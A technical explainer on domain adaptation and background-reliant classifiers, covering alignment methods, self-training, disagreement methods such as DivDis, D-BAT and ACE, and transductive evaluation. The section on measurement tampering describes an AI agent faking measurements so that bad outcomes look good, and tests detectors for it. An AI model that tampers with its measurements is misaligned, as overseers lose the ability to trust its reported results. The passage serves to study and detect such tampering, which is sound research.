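1. Pass a batch of source and target pictures through the extractor.
2. Compute the class loss from the source pictures and their class labels.
3. Compute the domain loss from all the pictures and their domain labels.
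4. Adjust the label predictor to lower the class loss, and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
5. Adjust the extractor to lower the class loss and *raise* the domain loss.

A gradient reversal layer placed between the extractor and the domain classifier makes step 5 possible with ordinary training software. Without the reversal, the extractor would learn features that make the domains *easier* to separate.

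Ganin and colleagues illustrate the method on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target data are the same crescents rotated by 35°, without labels. An ordinary network misclassifies part of the rotated crescents, while DANN finds a boundary that separates the classes in both domains. This problem has no spurious feature that a network could use instead of the right one.

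In the numerical example, the best domain classifier given x and b predicts "source" when the two have the same sign. The signs match in 81% of source pictures and 50% of target pictures, so the classifier is right 65% of the time on equal numbers of each. Given only x or only b, no domain classifier can be right more than 50% of the time.

### A bound on the target error

The main theoretical argument for alignment comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They prove that every rule h in a chosen family of classifiers satisfies

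target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½D + λ*,

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

The *source error* is how often h is wrong on source data, which the developer can estimate from labelled source pictures.

The *divergence* D measures how much the source and target differ, as far as this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate D because it compares classifiers with each other, not with the correct labels. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source from target and approximate D as 2(1 − 2 × that classifier's error), which is the quantity DANN is designed to reduce.

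The *joint error* λ* (unrelated to the penalty weight λ) is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the family can achieve. Estimating it requires class labels from the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½D, and their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

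Ben-David and colleagues focus on the case where λ* is small, because if no rule does well in both domains there is little point in training on the source. This is reasonable when the features are fixed, but alignment changes the features, and λ* changes with them. An extractor can lower the divergence while discarding the information that a single rule would need to work in both domains, and the unlabelled data can't be used to detect this.

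### Why alignment can keep the background

All the terms can be calculated for the numerical example, taking linear rules on the features that the extractor outputs.

| Features and rule | Source error | ½D | λ* | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and b, sign of x + 1.47b | 4.0% | 30.7% | 26.7% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| b only, sign of b | 5.0% | 0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| x only, sign of x | 15.9% | 0% | 31.7% | 47.6% | 15.9% |

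The developer can estimate only the source error and the divergence. Their sum is 34.7% for the mixed rule, 15.9% for the core feature x and 5.0% for the background b, so the background scores best even though it is the worst of the three on the target. Half of the pictures in each domain show water, so b is perfectly aligned, and its source accuracy is 95%, compared with 84% for x. Using the usual training loss instead of accuracy also favours b, because the best achievable source loss (the average negative log-probability of the right class) is about 0.20 with b and 0.36 with x.

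For a single score αx + βb, the CORAL loss is 0.81α²β². This is zero if either weight is zero, so the penalty discourages mixing bird and background but doesn't favour either one. The decorrelation penalty on the same score is β², which is zero only if the score ignores the background. With a large λ, the alignment objective has one local minimum near the pure background rule and another near the pure bird rule. Gradient training could end up at either, depending on where it starts, but the minimum near the background rule is lower.

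*Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) discusses a more extreme case. In the source domain, points with label 1 lie at the upper left of a plane and points with label 0 at the lower right. In the target domain, points with label 1 lie at the upper right and points with label 0 at the lower left. The vertical coordinate predicts the label perfectly in both domains. The horizontal coordinate has the same distribution in both domains and also predicts the label perfectly in the source. But the rule learned from it is wrong on every target point. With one source and no target labels, no method can determine from the data which coordinate to keep.

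Alignment does help if the misleading feature is distributed differently in the target. If every target point in that plane had a horizontal coordinate of zero, the horizontal coordinate would no longer be aligned, and the penalty would favour the vertical one. This is partly the case in Waterbirds, where water appears in 26% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures. A domain classifier that uses only the background can therefore reach 62% accuracy on equal numbers of training and test pictures. The class proportions barely differ between the two sets, so a feature that records only the bird is almost aligned. The penalty therefore discourages using the background, but only because water is more common in the test set. If the test set had 26% water and no link between bird and background, the penalty would no longer discourage using the background, even though relying on it would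 still cause errors.

This weakness is well known in the related field of domain generalisation. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* (2022) notes that methods based on invariant features may fail when the labels correlate more strongly with spurious features than with invariant ones. This is the case in both Waterbirds and the numerical example.

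### A map that aligns the domains and ruins the classifier

In the numerical example, alignment fails by keeping a bad feature. It can also damage a good one. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case with a single input number u:

- Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0. The label is 1 if u is above −½, and 0 otherwise.
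- Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. The label is 1 if u is below 3/2, and 0 otherwise.

Answering 1 when u lies between −½ and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, classifies every input correctly in both domains. If the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned under CORAL, MMD and DANN. But the label is now 1 above ½ for source features and 1 below ½ for target features. For example, the source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, but the first has label 1 and the second has label 0.

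At any given feature value, a classifier's answer is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source error and target error always sum to 1. A classifier with no source errors therefore gets every target example wrong. The map raises λ* in the bound from 0 to 1.

The extractor would have worked if it had replaced every target input u with 2 − u instead of u − 1. The features would again be uniform between 0 and 1, but the label would be 1 for features above ½ in both domains. The two maps have the same alignment loss and the same source loss, so telling which one is right requires target labels.

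Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of the upper bound that replaces λ* with the average difference between the domains in the probability of class 1 given the features. For b in the numerical example, a picture with water shows a waterbird with probability 0.95 in the source and 0.5 in the target, so this term is 0.45. The bound is then 0.05 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.50, which equals the actual target error. For x the term is zero, and the bound again equals the actual error, 15.9%. This version describes what goes wrong better than the original bound, but it also needs target labels.

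### When class proportions differ

Perfect alignment also causes a problem if class proportions differ between the two domains. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them must predict "waterbird" equally often in both. It cannot match two different true proportions, so its source and target errors must add up to at least the difference between those proportions.

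Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(classes) − d(features))²,

provided that d(classes) is at least as large as d(features). Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For fixed class proportions, the better the alignment, the larger the error that the bound guarantees.

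*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* uses a version of Waterbirds in which the target consists only of waterbirds on land and the other three groups form the source. Waterbirds are 22% of the source and 100% of the target. With perfectly aligned features, the sum of the two errors is at least 29% by the formula and at least 78% by the simpler counting argument.

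The formula is far from tight, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In their counterexample, the classes are balanced in both domains and the errors sum to 1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0. It also gives 0 in the numerical example. Unequal class proportions are therefore a separate danger from background reliance, and correcting them does not by itself remove that reliance.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on handwritten and photographed digits, DANN's target accuracy rose quickly and then declined while its source accuracy kept improving. The class proportions of those datasets differ, which fits the theory, but the decline could also have other causes.

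### The reply: generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) respond in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* by changing what alignment should match. Under their condition, *generalised label shift*, features have the same distribution in source and target *within each class*, though class proportions may differ. Ordinary label shift requires the raw inputs to have the same distribution within each class, which is rarely realistic, since a waterbird photographed at night has different pixels from one photographed by day.

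This condition does separate bird from background. Among waterbirds, x has the same distribution in source and target, but the background does not, because 95% of source waterbirds are on water, compared with 50% of target waterbirds. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, under generalised label shift, a classifier's source and target errors sum to at most twice its source error on its worst class. For x, this bound is 2 × 15.9% = 31.7%, which equals the true sum. For b, the same calculation would give a bound of 10%, but the true sum is 55%.

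The difficulty is enforcing a condition on target classes without target class labels. Their method first estimates how common each class is in the target, then gives each source picture the weight

w = share of its class in the target / share of its class in the source,

and finally aligns the *weighted* source features with the target features.

It estimates the shares by comparing the classifier's errors on the source with its predictions on the target. Suppose that only 20% of the birds in the target of the numerical example are waterbirds, with backgrounds still unrelated to class. The sign of x predicts "waterbird" for 84% of source waterbirds, 16% of source landbirds and 29.5% of target pictures. The share q of waterbirds in the target therefore satisfies 0.84q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.295, so q is 20%, and the weights are 0.4 for waterbirds and 1.6 for landbirds. With more classes, the calculation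 requires solving a system of equations.

It works because the error rates of x within each class are the same in both domains, which is not true of a classifier that uses the background.

| Rule used for the estimate | Target pictures it calls waterbirds | Estimated share of waterbirds | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Sign of x + 1.47b | 41% | 40% | 20% |
| Sign of b | 50% | 50% | 20% |

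The sign of b leads to weights of 1 for both classes, and b is perfectly aligned under those weights, so the method would find nothing to correct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues recompute the weights throughout training and prove that the weights stay stable once the source error is zero and the weighted features match. They note that this does not guarantee convergence to the true weights. In their experiments, the weighted versions improved on the originals most where class proportions differed most. This is evidence that the method corrects for differing class proportions, as it was designed to, but not that it removes background correlations.

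Matching the weighted features is necessary for generalised label shift but not sufficient. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it becomes sufficient if the feature space divides into separate regions, one for each class, and every picture falls in the region for its class in *both* domains. The background does not meet this condition, since half of the target waterbirds fall in the landbird region. In the 100% variant of Waterbirds, though, the background meets it on the source, so the failure on the target cannot be detected from source data alone.

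Conditional domain-adversarial networks (CDAN), a variant of DANN, use the network's own predictions in place of the missing labels. They give the domain classifier each picture's features combined with the network's class probabilities. This does not correct a network that already relies on the background. If the network classifies every picture with water as a waterbird, then b equals "water" for every *predicted* waterbird in both domains, and the features appear to match within each class.

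### What later theory adds

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, show that when class proportions differ between the two domains, no extractor can make features match both overall and within each class, unless the features of some classes are so alike that they no longer distinguish those classes properly. Otherwise, even if features match within each class, mixing the classes in different proportions gives different overall distributions. Luo and Ren also prove that no extractor alone can make the joint distribution of features and classes equal in the two domains, because changing the features doesn't change the proportion of waterbirds, so some weighting is always necessary.

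They also prove that correct weights and features that match within each class are enough to make the weighted source error equal the target error for every classifier on those features. When either condition fails, the gap between the two errors is at most a constant times the sum of two quantities, one for the remaining difference in class proportions and one for the remaining difference in features within classes. They also prove a converse, which assumes that the class proportions differ at least as much as the features do. Under that assumption, if features differ within classes, then the class that a given feature indicates must also differ to some extent between source and target.

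In the numerical example, the class proportions are equal, so the class weights are already correct, and the problem with b comes entirely from the difference within classes. Class weights can't correct this because the proportions that changed are those of the four groups. Weighting the source pictures by class and background together, as Makar and colleagues do, would correct it.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) addresses cases where one combination of class and background is missing from the source. It matches distributions to estimate the proportion of each class-background group in the target, where only the class label is unknown. If either of the two groups on the background that has both classes in the source becomes very rare, in the source or the target, the method's predictions can become worse than those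 of two deliberately incorrect baselines. The method also distinguishes groups by background, so it needs background labels, which alignment seemed to avoid.

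## What can be done when nobody has labelled the backgrounds?

Without background labels, a developer can't measure how strongly the features depend on the background, and alignment may leave background information in them. Self-training and *disagreement methods* both try to extract more information from the target inputs. Disagreement methods train several classifiers that all fit the source data but give different answers on the target data, and someone then has to choose between them.

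### Self-training

In basic self-training, the developer trains a model on the source data, uses it to predict the classes of the target inputs, and retrains it with those predictions as labels (*pseudo-labels*). Tent uses a closely related method, entropy minimisation, which makes the model's predictions on target inputs more confident.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, both procedures can remove a classifier's reliance on the background, even though neither refers to the background. Their classifier computes a score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and predicts the class from its sign. The signal x₁ determines the class, and x₂ is a spurious feature, such as the background. In the source data, x₂ is correlated with the class. In the target data, x₂ is normally distributed with mean zero and is independent of both the class and x₁.

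Training starts from the source classifier and minimises the average of exp(−|score|) over the unlabelled target inputs, while keeping the length of the weight vector at 1. The exponential stands in for entropy, since it is 1 when the score is zero and the prediction is most uncertain, and falls towards 0 as the score moves away from zero. Pseudo-labelling produces exactly the same training steps if the model relabels the target inputs after every step.

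### Why confidence can shrink the background weight

For a given target picture, μ is the part of the score that comes from the signal. The background adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and σ grows with the weight w₂.

If μ = 2, the loss is 0.14 without the background and averages 0.20 with it when σ = 1. The loss curve is steep near zero and flatter further out, so a background that pushes the score towards zero raises the loss more than an equal push away from zero lowers it. In this example, training therefore reduces w₂ to lower the loss.

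If μ = 0, the loss is 1 without the background and averages 0.52 with the background at σ = 1. Any push away from zero lowers the loss, so training on this picture increases the background weight w₂. That weight shrinks overall only if the pictures with a clear signal outweigh those with μ near zero.

This is why the theorem assumes a good starting classifier. The part of its weight vector on the signal must have a length of at least ½, the background must add little variation to its scores, and its average loss on the target must be low. The signal must form well-separated clusters, each with a single smooth peak. Under these conditions, training drives the background weight as close to zero as desired.

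Training can increase the background weight even when the average loss is low. Chen and colleagues describe a target in which the model already classifies most pictures with near certainty but is undecided about a few. The pictures it is certain about have almost no effect on training because their loss is nearly flat, so the remaining few increase the background weight.

### When the first guesses follow the background

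In the numerical example, the best source rule is the sign of x + 1.10b if b equals c in 90% of source pictures, and the sign of x + 1.74b if b equals c in 97%. Entropy minimisation with the same loss then leads to opposite results in the two cases.

| Share of source pictures with b = c | Starting rule | Target accuracy at the start | Rule after entropy minimisation | Target accuracy afterwards |
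|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Sign of x + 1.10b | 72% | Sign of x | 84% |
| 97% | Sign of x + 1.74b | 61% | Sign of b | 50% |

The dividing point is a background weight of about 1.5. The rule from the original example has a weight of 1.47, close enough that a small change in the data could change the direction training takes.

The distribution of the background feature b matters too. If b were normally distributed in the target with variance 1, as the theorem assumes, training from either starting rule would lead to the sign of x. But b takes only two values, so a classifier that uses b alone has no inputs near its decision boundary.

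Pseudo-labels show the same problem. On the target, the sign of x + 1.47b matches the true class for 66% of pictures and the background for 84%. A common safeguard is to keep only confident pseudo-labels. Keeping those with a predicted probability of at least 90% raises the share that is correct to 79%, but it also raises the share that matches the background to 95%. Retraining on these labels therefore favours using the background over the bird.

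Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal with neural networks, which they tested on target images held out from self-training.

| Task | Accuracy before self-training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs of faces; hair colour matches gender in all source images | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits; colour matches the digit with probability 0.95 in the source | 82% | 91% |
| Two groups of digits; colour is correlated with the group in the source | 94% | 96% |
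| Ten digits; colour matches the digit with probability 0.97 in the source | 72% | 67% |

In the two-group task, they also checked whether the improvement happened the way the theory predicts. For 9,251 of 10,000 test digits, the score averaged over colours kept its sign and moved away from zero, while colour changed the score less than before. These colours are not normally distributed, so self-training can work outside the theorem's exact conditions.

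*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that the conditions are hardly practical because they require an accurate source model and a target without the spurious correlation. The Waterbirds test set has no such correlation, but a developer can't check the source model's accuracy without target class labels.

### ICON: clustering the target before using source labels

Pseudo-labels inherit the background correlation because they come from a source classifier. Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023), in *Make the U in UDA Matter*, avoid this by first clustering the target pictures without source labels. Their method, *invariant consistency learning* (ICON), trains a classifier to fit both the source classes and the target clusters. If either the bird or the background could explain the source labels, but the target pictures cluster by bird, only a classifier that relies on the bird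 fits both.

ICON works as follows:

1. A separate cluster head, trained from scratch, groups target pictures whose largest features are the same ones. The number of clusters equals the number of classes.
2. For each pair of source pictures, the classifier learns to make similar predictions if they have the same class label and different predictions if they don't.
3. For each pair of target pictures, it does the same using their clusters instead of class labels.
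4. An ordinary classification loss on the source attaches names such as "waterbird" to the predictions, and a self-training loss can add pseudo-labels.
5. A further penalty on the variance of the two pair losses keeps one domain from dominating the other.

The similarity of two predictions is the product of their class probabilities, summed over the classes. Two pictures with waterbird probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The clusters have no names, so the cluster head can put two pictures in the same group without indicating whether they show waterbirds. The method therefore has to work with pairs.

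Yue and colleagues prove that ICON finds the right classifier under two assumptions, one of which is that the target clusters correspond to the classes. The numerical example violates this assumption, because b splits the target into two separate groups, whereas the values of x for waterbirds and landbirds overlap. The cluster head would therefore separate land from water, and this grouping would match the source labels 95% of the time. Yue and colleagues use pretrained features and modified copies of the images to make class differences stand out more, but neither guarantees clusters that correspond to the classes.

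The other assumption is that the core feature is the only one that fits both the source classes and the target clusters. If the target contains only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, bird and background produce the same two clusters, and nothing in the unlabelled pictures indicates which cluster contains the waterbirds. Collecting more varied pictures, including some waterbirds on water, would remove this ambiguity.

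Yue and colleagues measured how much each component contributes on two sets of object images. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four visual styles, and VisDA-2017 involves a shift from synthetic images to real photographs. Their baseline is FixMatch, a self-training method.

| Method | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| With the pair losses | 74.1% | 82.0% |
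| With the pair losses and the variance penalty | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| Full method, twice as many clusters as classes | 69.7% | 78.6% |
| Full method, half as many clusters as classes | 67.5% | 76.2% |

Much of the gain disappears if the number of clusters is wrong. During training on VisDA-2017, the accuracy of FixMatch and another self-training method rose and then fell, while ICON's kept rising almost steadily. The other self-training method labelled most real knives as skateboards, apparently because it had learned to separate a curved blade from a flat board, whereas ICON also used handles and wheels.

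Style and appearance vary in many ways in these datasets, so the results do not isolate background correlations. ICON also brought little or no improvement in estimating wealth from satellite images and predicting molecular properties. Yue and colleagues suggest that these tasks lacked suitable pretraining and a well-defined number of classes.

### Training classifiers to disagree

In the 100% variant of Waterbirds, a bird classifier and a background classifier fit the source data equally well. Self-training produces only one of them, whereas disagreement methods are designed to find both by searching for classifiers that agree on the source data but differ on the target data.

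*DivDis*, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced, uses one feature extractor with several classifiers, or *heads*, on top. For two heads, the training objective is

source loss of both heads + λ₁ × mutual information between their target predictions + λ₂ × regulariser.

Mutual information is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's, and highest when the first prediction always determines the second. The regulariser keeps each head from predicting the same class for every target image by bringing the head's overall class proportions close to chosen values, usually the proportions in the source data.

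Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information between the heads' predictions instead of simply maximising disagreement. Two heads can disagree on every input while both using only the background, if one reverses the other's answers. The mutual information penalty is as large for this pair as for a pair that always agrees.

*D-BAT*, short for diversity-by-disagreement training, does reward maximum disagreement, but it relies on the source loss to rule out reversed answers. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first train one classifier in the ordinary way. They then train a second one on the source loss plus a weight α times

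−log(p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)),

averaged over the target pictures, where p₁(0) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class 0, and so on. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the two predictions differ. If both classifiers give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes the connection between D-BAT and Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which rest on similar reasoning. The right classifier is assumed to be one of those that fit the source, so the first classifier's target error is no larger than its greatest disagreement with any of them on the target. D-BAT searches for the one that disagrees with it most.

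Pagliardini and colleagues prove in a simplified case that if the first classifier uses one of two equally predictive features, the second will use the other. The proof requires unlabelled data with feature combinations absent from the source, such as waterbirds on land. When each digit's colour matched the digit perfectly in the source, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy on randomly coloured digits, and the better of the two D-BAT classifiers reached 90.2%.

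D-BAT can fail if the source and target pictures are easy to tell apart. The second classifier can then give the same answers as the first on source pictures and the opposite answers on target pictures, without learning anything new about birds.

### How often bird and background disagree in the target

The *mix rate* is the share of target inputs for which the two concepts imply different labels. For bird and background, it is the share of pictures that show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. It is 50% in both the Waterbirds test set and the target of the numerical example.

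DivDis and D-BAT work best when the correct pair of classifiers has a low penalty, which happens at different mix rates for the two methods. If bird and background are balanced in the target and the mix rate is 50%, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier have zero mutual information. At a mix rate of 10%, their mutual information is 0.37, more than half of the maximum of 0.69, so DivDis, which penalises mutual information, pushes its heads away from the right answer. D-BAT's penalty is zero only if the two classifiers disagree on every picture, which the correct pair does only at a mix rate of 100%.

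Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this independently in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Each image paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and in the source data each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when a method was used at other mix rates, and neither changing the penalty's weight nor adding more classifiers made up for the loss.

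D-BAT can still help when this assumption is only partly met. Pagliardini and colleagues ran a similar digit-and-vehicle test at a mix rate of 50%, and the better D-BAT classifier reached 73.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. With a small penalty weight, the source loss limits how much disagreement D-BAT produces.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees little. A large collection of classifiers can fit the source and differ from one another on at least half of the target, while none beats random guessing there. Success therefore depends on which features the network tends to learn. In their tests, replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining with the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. They also constructed two sets of unlabelled data for the same source task that reversed which of two networks performed better. With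 D-BAT, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy on one set and 55.4% on the other, while a convolutional network reached 56.7% and 77.0%.

### ACE: disagreeing on only some pictures

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, require disagreement on only part of the target. The developer sets a lower bound r on the mix rate, and ACE asks the heads to disagree on that share of the pictures. With two heads and two classes, one training step goes as follows:

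1. Train both heads on a batch of source pictures with their class labels.
2. For each target picture in the batch, compute the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, by multiplying their separate probabilities. Do the same for the answers 1 and 0.
3. Select the k pictures with the highest probability of (0, 1) and the k with the highest probability of (1, 0), where k is half of r times the number of target pictures in the batch.
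4. Treat those answers as labels and train the heads to give them more confidently.

The target loss is therefore

(1/k) Σ [ℓ₁(0) + ℓ₂(1)] over the pictures selected for (0, 1) + (1/k) Σ [ℓ₁(1) + ℓ₂(0)] over the pictures selected for (1, 0),

where ℓ₁(0) is the negative logarithm of the probability that head 1 gives to class 0. In a batch of 64 target pictures, r = 0.5 selects 16 pictures for each pair of answers, and r = 0.1 selects 3 after rounding down. The heads are free to agree on the rest. Training starts with r at zero and raises it gradually, so the heads begin with the pictures on which they already differ most. If the two kinds of disagreement are not equally common, a variant selects the likeliest cases of either kind together.

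The three penalties make different assumptions about the target:

| Method | What it asks of the heads on the target | Mix rates at which the correct pair has the lowest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Statistically independent predictions | The rate expected if the concepts are unrelated, 50% when they are balanced |
| D-BAT | Different predictions on every picture | 100% |
| ACE | Confidently different predictions on a chosen share of pictures | Any rate at or above the chosen share, if each kind of disagreement is common enough |

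The last row follows from how ACE selects pictures. If there are at least k waterbirds on land and k landbirds on water, the correct heads can fill both selections with these pictures and reach a loss of zero. If there are too few of either, the selection includes a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and the loss penalises the correct heads for agreeing on it.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image, text and artificial datasets in which two concepts matched perfectly in the source. They set the target mix rate to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% and scored how well the two heads recovered both concepts. ACE with r = 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 10% but got worse as the rate rose. With r = 0.5, ACE did best at rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. D-BAT also performed poorly on datasets where neither concept was much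 easier to learn, because its first classifier could then mix the two concepts.

With ACE, the developer must therefore choose the assumed mix rate well instead of relying on a fixed one. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several values of r and choosing the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out source and target inputs. This gave a very strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on more realistic images, but they used the true mix rates and test results to decide how large a rise to allow. Some of them work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the work, and the method has a patent pending. Benoit and colleagues' independent tests predate ACE and do not cover it.

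### Tampered measurements in language models

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to *measurement tampering detection*, a problem that doesn't involve images. An AI agent carries out tasks, and several measurements indicate whether each outcome was good. The agent could tamper with the measurements to make a bad outcome look good, so the aim is to distinguish real successes from faked ones.

The source data are trusted cases, in which all the measurements are accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" always match. The two can differ in untrusted cases, which serve as the unlabelled target inputs. The measurements correspond to the background, and the actual outcome corresponds to the bird.

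In these tests, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so only one kind of disagreement is possible. ACE therefore trains one head to answer "bad" and the other to answer "good" on the selected cases. This also shows which head tracks the actual outcome, since it must be the one that answers "bad".

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE with r = 0.1 on two benchmarks, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. About 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted cases were fake. A probe, which is a small classifier that detects signs of tampering in a model's internal features, did best on both benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the first and 0.961 on the second. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the first benchmark and clearly beat two simpler baselines on the second. DivDis also beat those baselines but did worse than ACE.

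The probe learns from untrusted cases whose measurements contradict one another, whereas ACE doesn't use the untrusted measurements. ACE could therefore help against an agent that always tampers with every measurement and leaves no contradictions, though these tests didn't include one.

### Choosing between the classifiers

Usually, the data contain no such asymmetry. If training succeeds, the developer has two classifiers that fit the source data, one that follows the bird and one that follows the background. More unlabelled pictures can't show which one is right, because the pictures could be the same if the developer wanted to classify backgrounds.

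Lee and colleagues illustrate the choice between heads with cows on grass and camels on sand. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to distinguish an animal classifier from a background classifier. They therefore ask a person to label the target pictures on which the heads' predictions differ most. These are class labels from the target, so the final classifier depends on target labels as well as target inputs.

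Few labels are needed because they are used only to choose between trained heads. In the numerical example, suppose the heads are the sign of x and the sign of b. On a target picture where they differ, the sign of x is right 84% of the time. One label from such a picture therefore identifies the better head with probability 84%, and the majority of five labels with probability 97%. If the pictures are chosen at random, about twice as many labels are needed, because the heads agree on half of the pictures.

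On two image tasks with a perfect source correlation, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed two methods that used 128 labels for further training. On tumour images from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4%. Among the other methods for unlabelled data, the best self-training method reached 86.7% and DANN 68.4%. However, DivDis normally uses 16 labelled target images to choose a head, so not all the methods compared worked without target labels.

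Outside knowledge can replace the background labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that influence a prediction, on a picture that joined a digit to a vehicle. The highlights showed that one of the model's two heads relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle determines the class can choose the right head by looking at the highlights on one source picture.

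### HappyFaces and the clustering objection

Aligned AI created a small benchmark for this problem, HappyFaces, and presented it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with a word printed across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to learn one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows.

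If every labelled face has the matching emotion written across it, an emotion classifier and a text reader fit the labels equally well. Unlabelled images with a mismatched word, such as a smiling face with "SAD" across it, can distinguish the two, but a person still has to specify which was intended. Two classifiers that both read the word would average 75% accuracy, so the baseline is 75% rather than 50%. An early method from Aligned AI reached 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabelled images had a mismatched word.

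A commenter objected that the task is really clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, then use the labelled images to identify the two matching groups, smiling with "HAPPY" and not smiling with "SAD". Joining each matching group to one of the mismatched groups gives one classifier, and swapping the mismatched groups gives the other. The commenter accepted that this simple version probably wouldn't win because its first step ignores the labels. They suggested clustering that also uses the labelled images.

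The objection is largely right that gaps between groups make the task solvable. ACE also relies on these gaps, since training for confident answers moves the boundary between classes into regions with few images. But ACE uses the source labels from the start, which helps when the mismatched groups are small. At a mix rate of 10%, each mismatched group contains only about 5% of the images, and a clustering algorithm could easily split a large group instead of finding the mismatched ones.

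Another participant asked how to stop people from cropping the images so that one classifier sees only the word and the other only the face. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the two features are. The commenter who had raised the clustering objection agreed that it would be cheating on a benchmark, but said that engineers building a safety product would be expected to use such knowledge.

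## Why is using test inputs and domain labels not label leakage?

All of these methods train on pictures that later serve as the test. The rule against training on test data exists mainly to stop a model from learning the test answers. A method that uses only the test inputs and their domain labels can't learn the answers this way, because the class labels never enter the computation. Its score is therefore a valid measure of how well it labels those particular inputs, though not necessarily of how well it will label others.

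### The formal argument

*Predicting Strategic Behavior from Free Text* (2020) defines a transductive algorithm as a function. It takes labelled examples and a set of test inputs stripped of their labels, and it returns one label for each test input. With domain labels and random seeds added, the trained model is

f = A(S, T, D, R),

where S is the labelled source data, T = (t₁, …, tₘ) the target inputs, D their domain labels and R the random seeds. The target class labels C = (c₁, …, cₘ) don't appear.

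Suppose also that the seeds are independent of the data and that the source examples were collected independently of the target ones. Then the model f is independent of C given T and D. This means that someone who already knows the target inputs and domain labels would learn nothing more about the trained model from the class labels.

The condition "given T and D" is necessary because f and C are otherwise related. A target set with more pelicans contains different pictures, and training on different pictures produces a different model. Information about the number of pelicans reaches the model only through the pictures, which a classifier is supposed to use. However, the condition would also allow a domain label that reveals the class, which is a separate danger.

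To see what follows for the test score, let pⱼ(k) be the probability that target picture j has class k, given T and D. Since f carries no further information about C, its answer on picture j is right with probability pⱼ(f(tⱼ)). Averaging over the pictures gives

expected test score of f = (1/m) Σⱼ pⱼ(f(tⱼ)).

The right-hand side is the expected accuracy of f on this set of inputs, so the test score is an unbiased estimate of it. If training had used the class labels, the equation could fail, because f could match cⱼ more often than pⱼ implies.

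In the numerical example, a target picture with x = 0.3 shows a waterbird with probability 65%, whatever its background. Training on the target pairs (x, b) can change the model's answer for this picture, but not that probability. The best possible expected accuracy over the whole target therefore stays at 84%, even if a method trains on every target pair. On 5,794 such pictures, chance typically moves the score by only half a percentage point, so a score of 90% would be strong evidence that target class labels had leaked into training. For real photographs, nobody knows the best possible expected accuracy, so a high score alone doesn't prove leakage.

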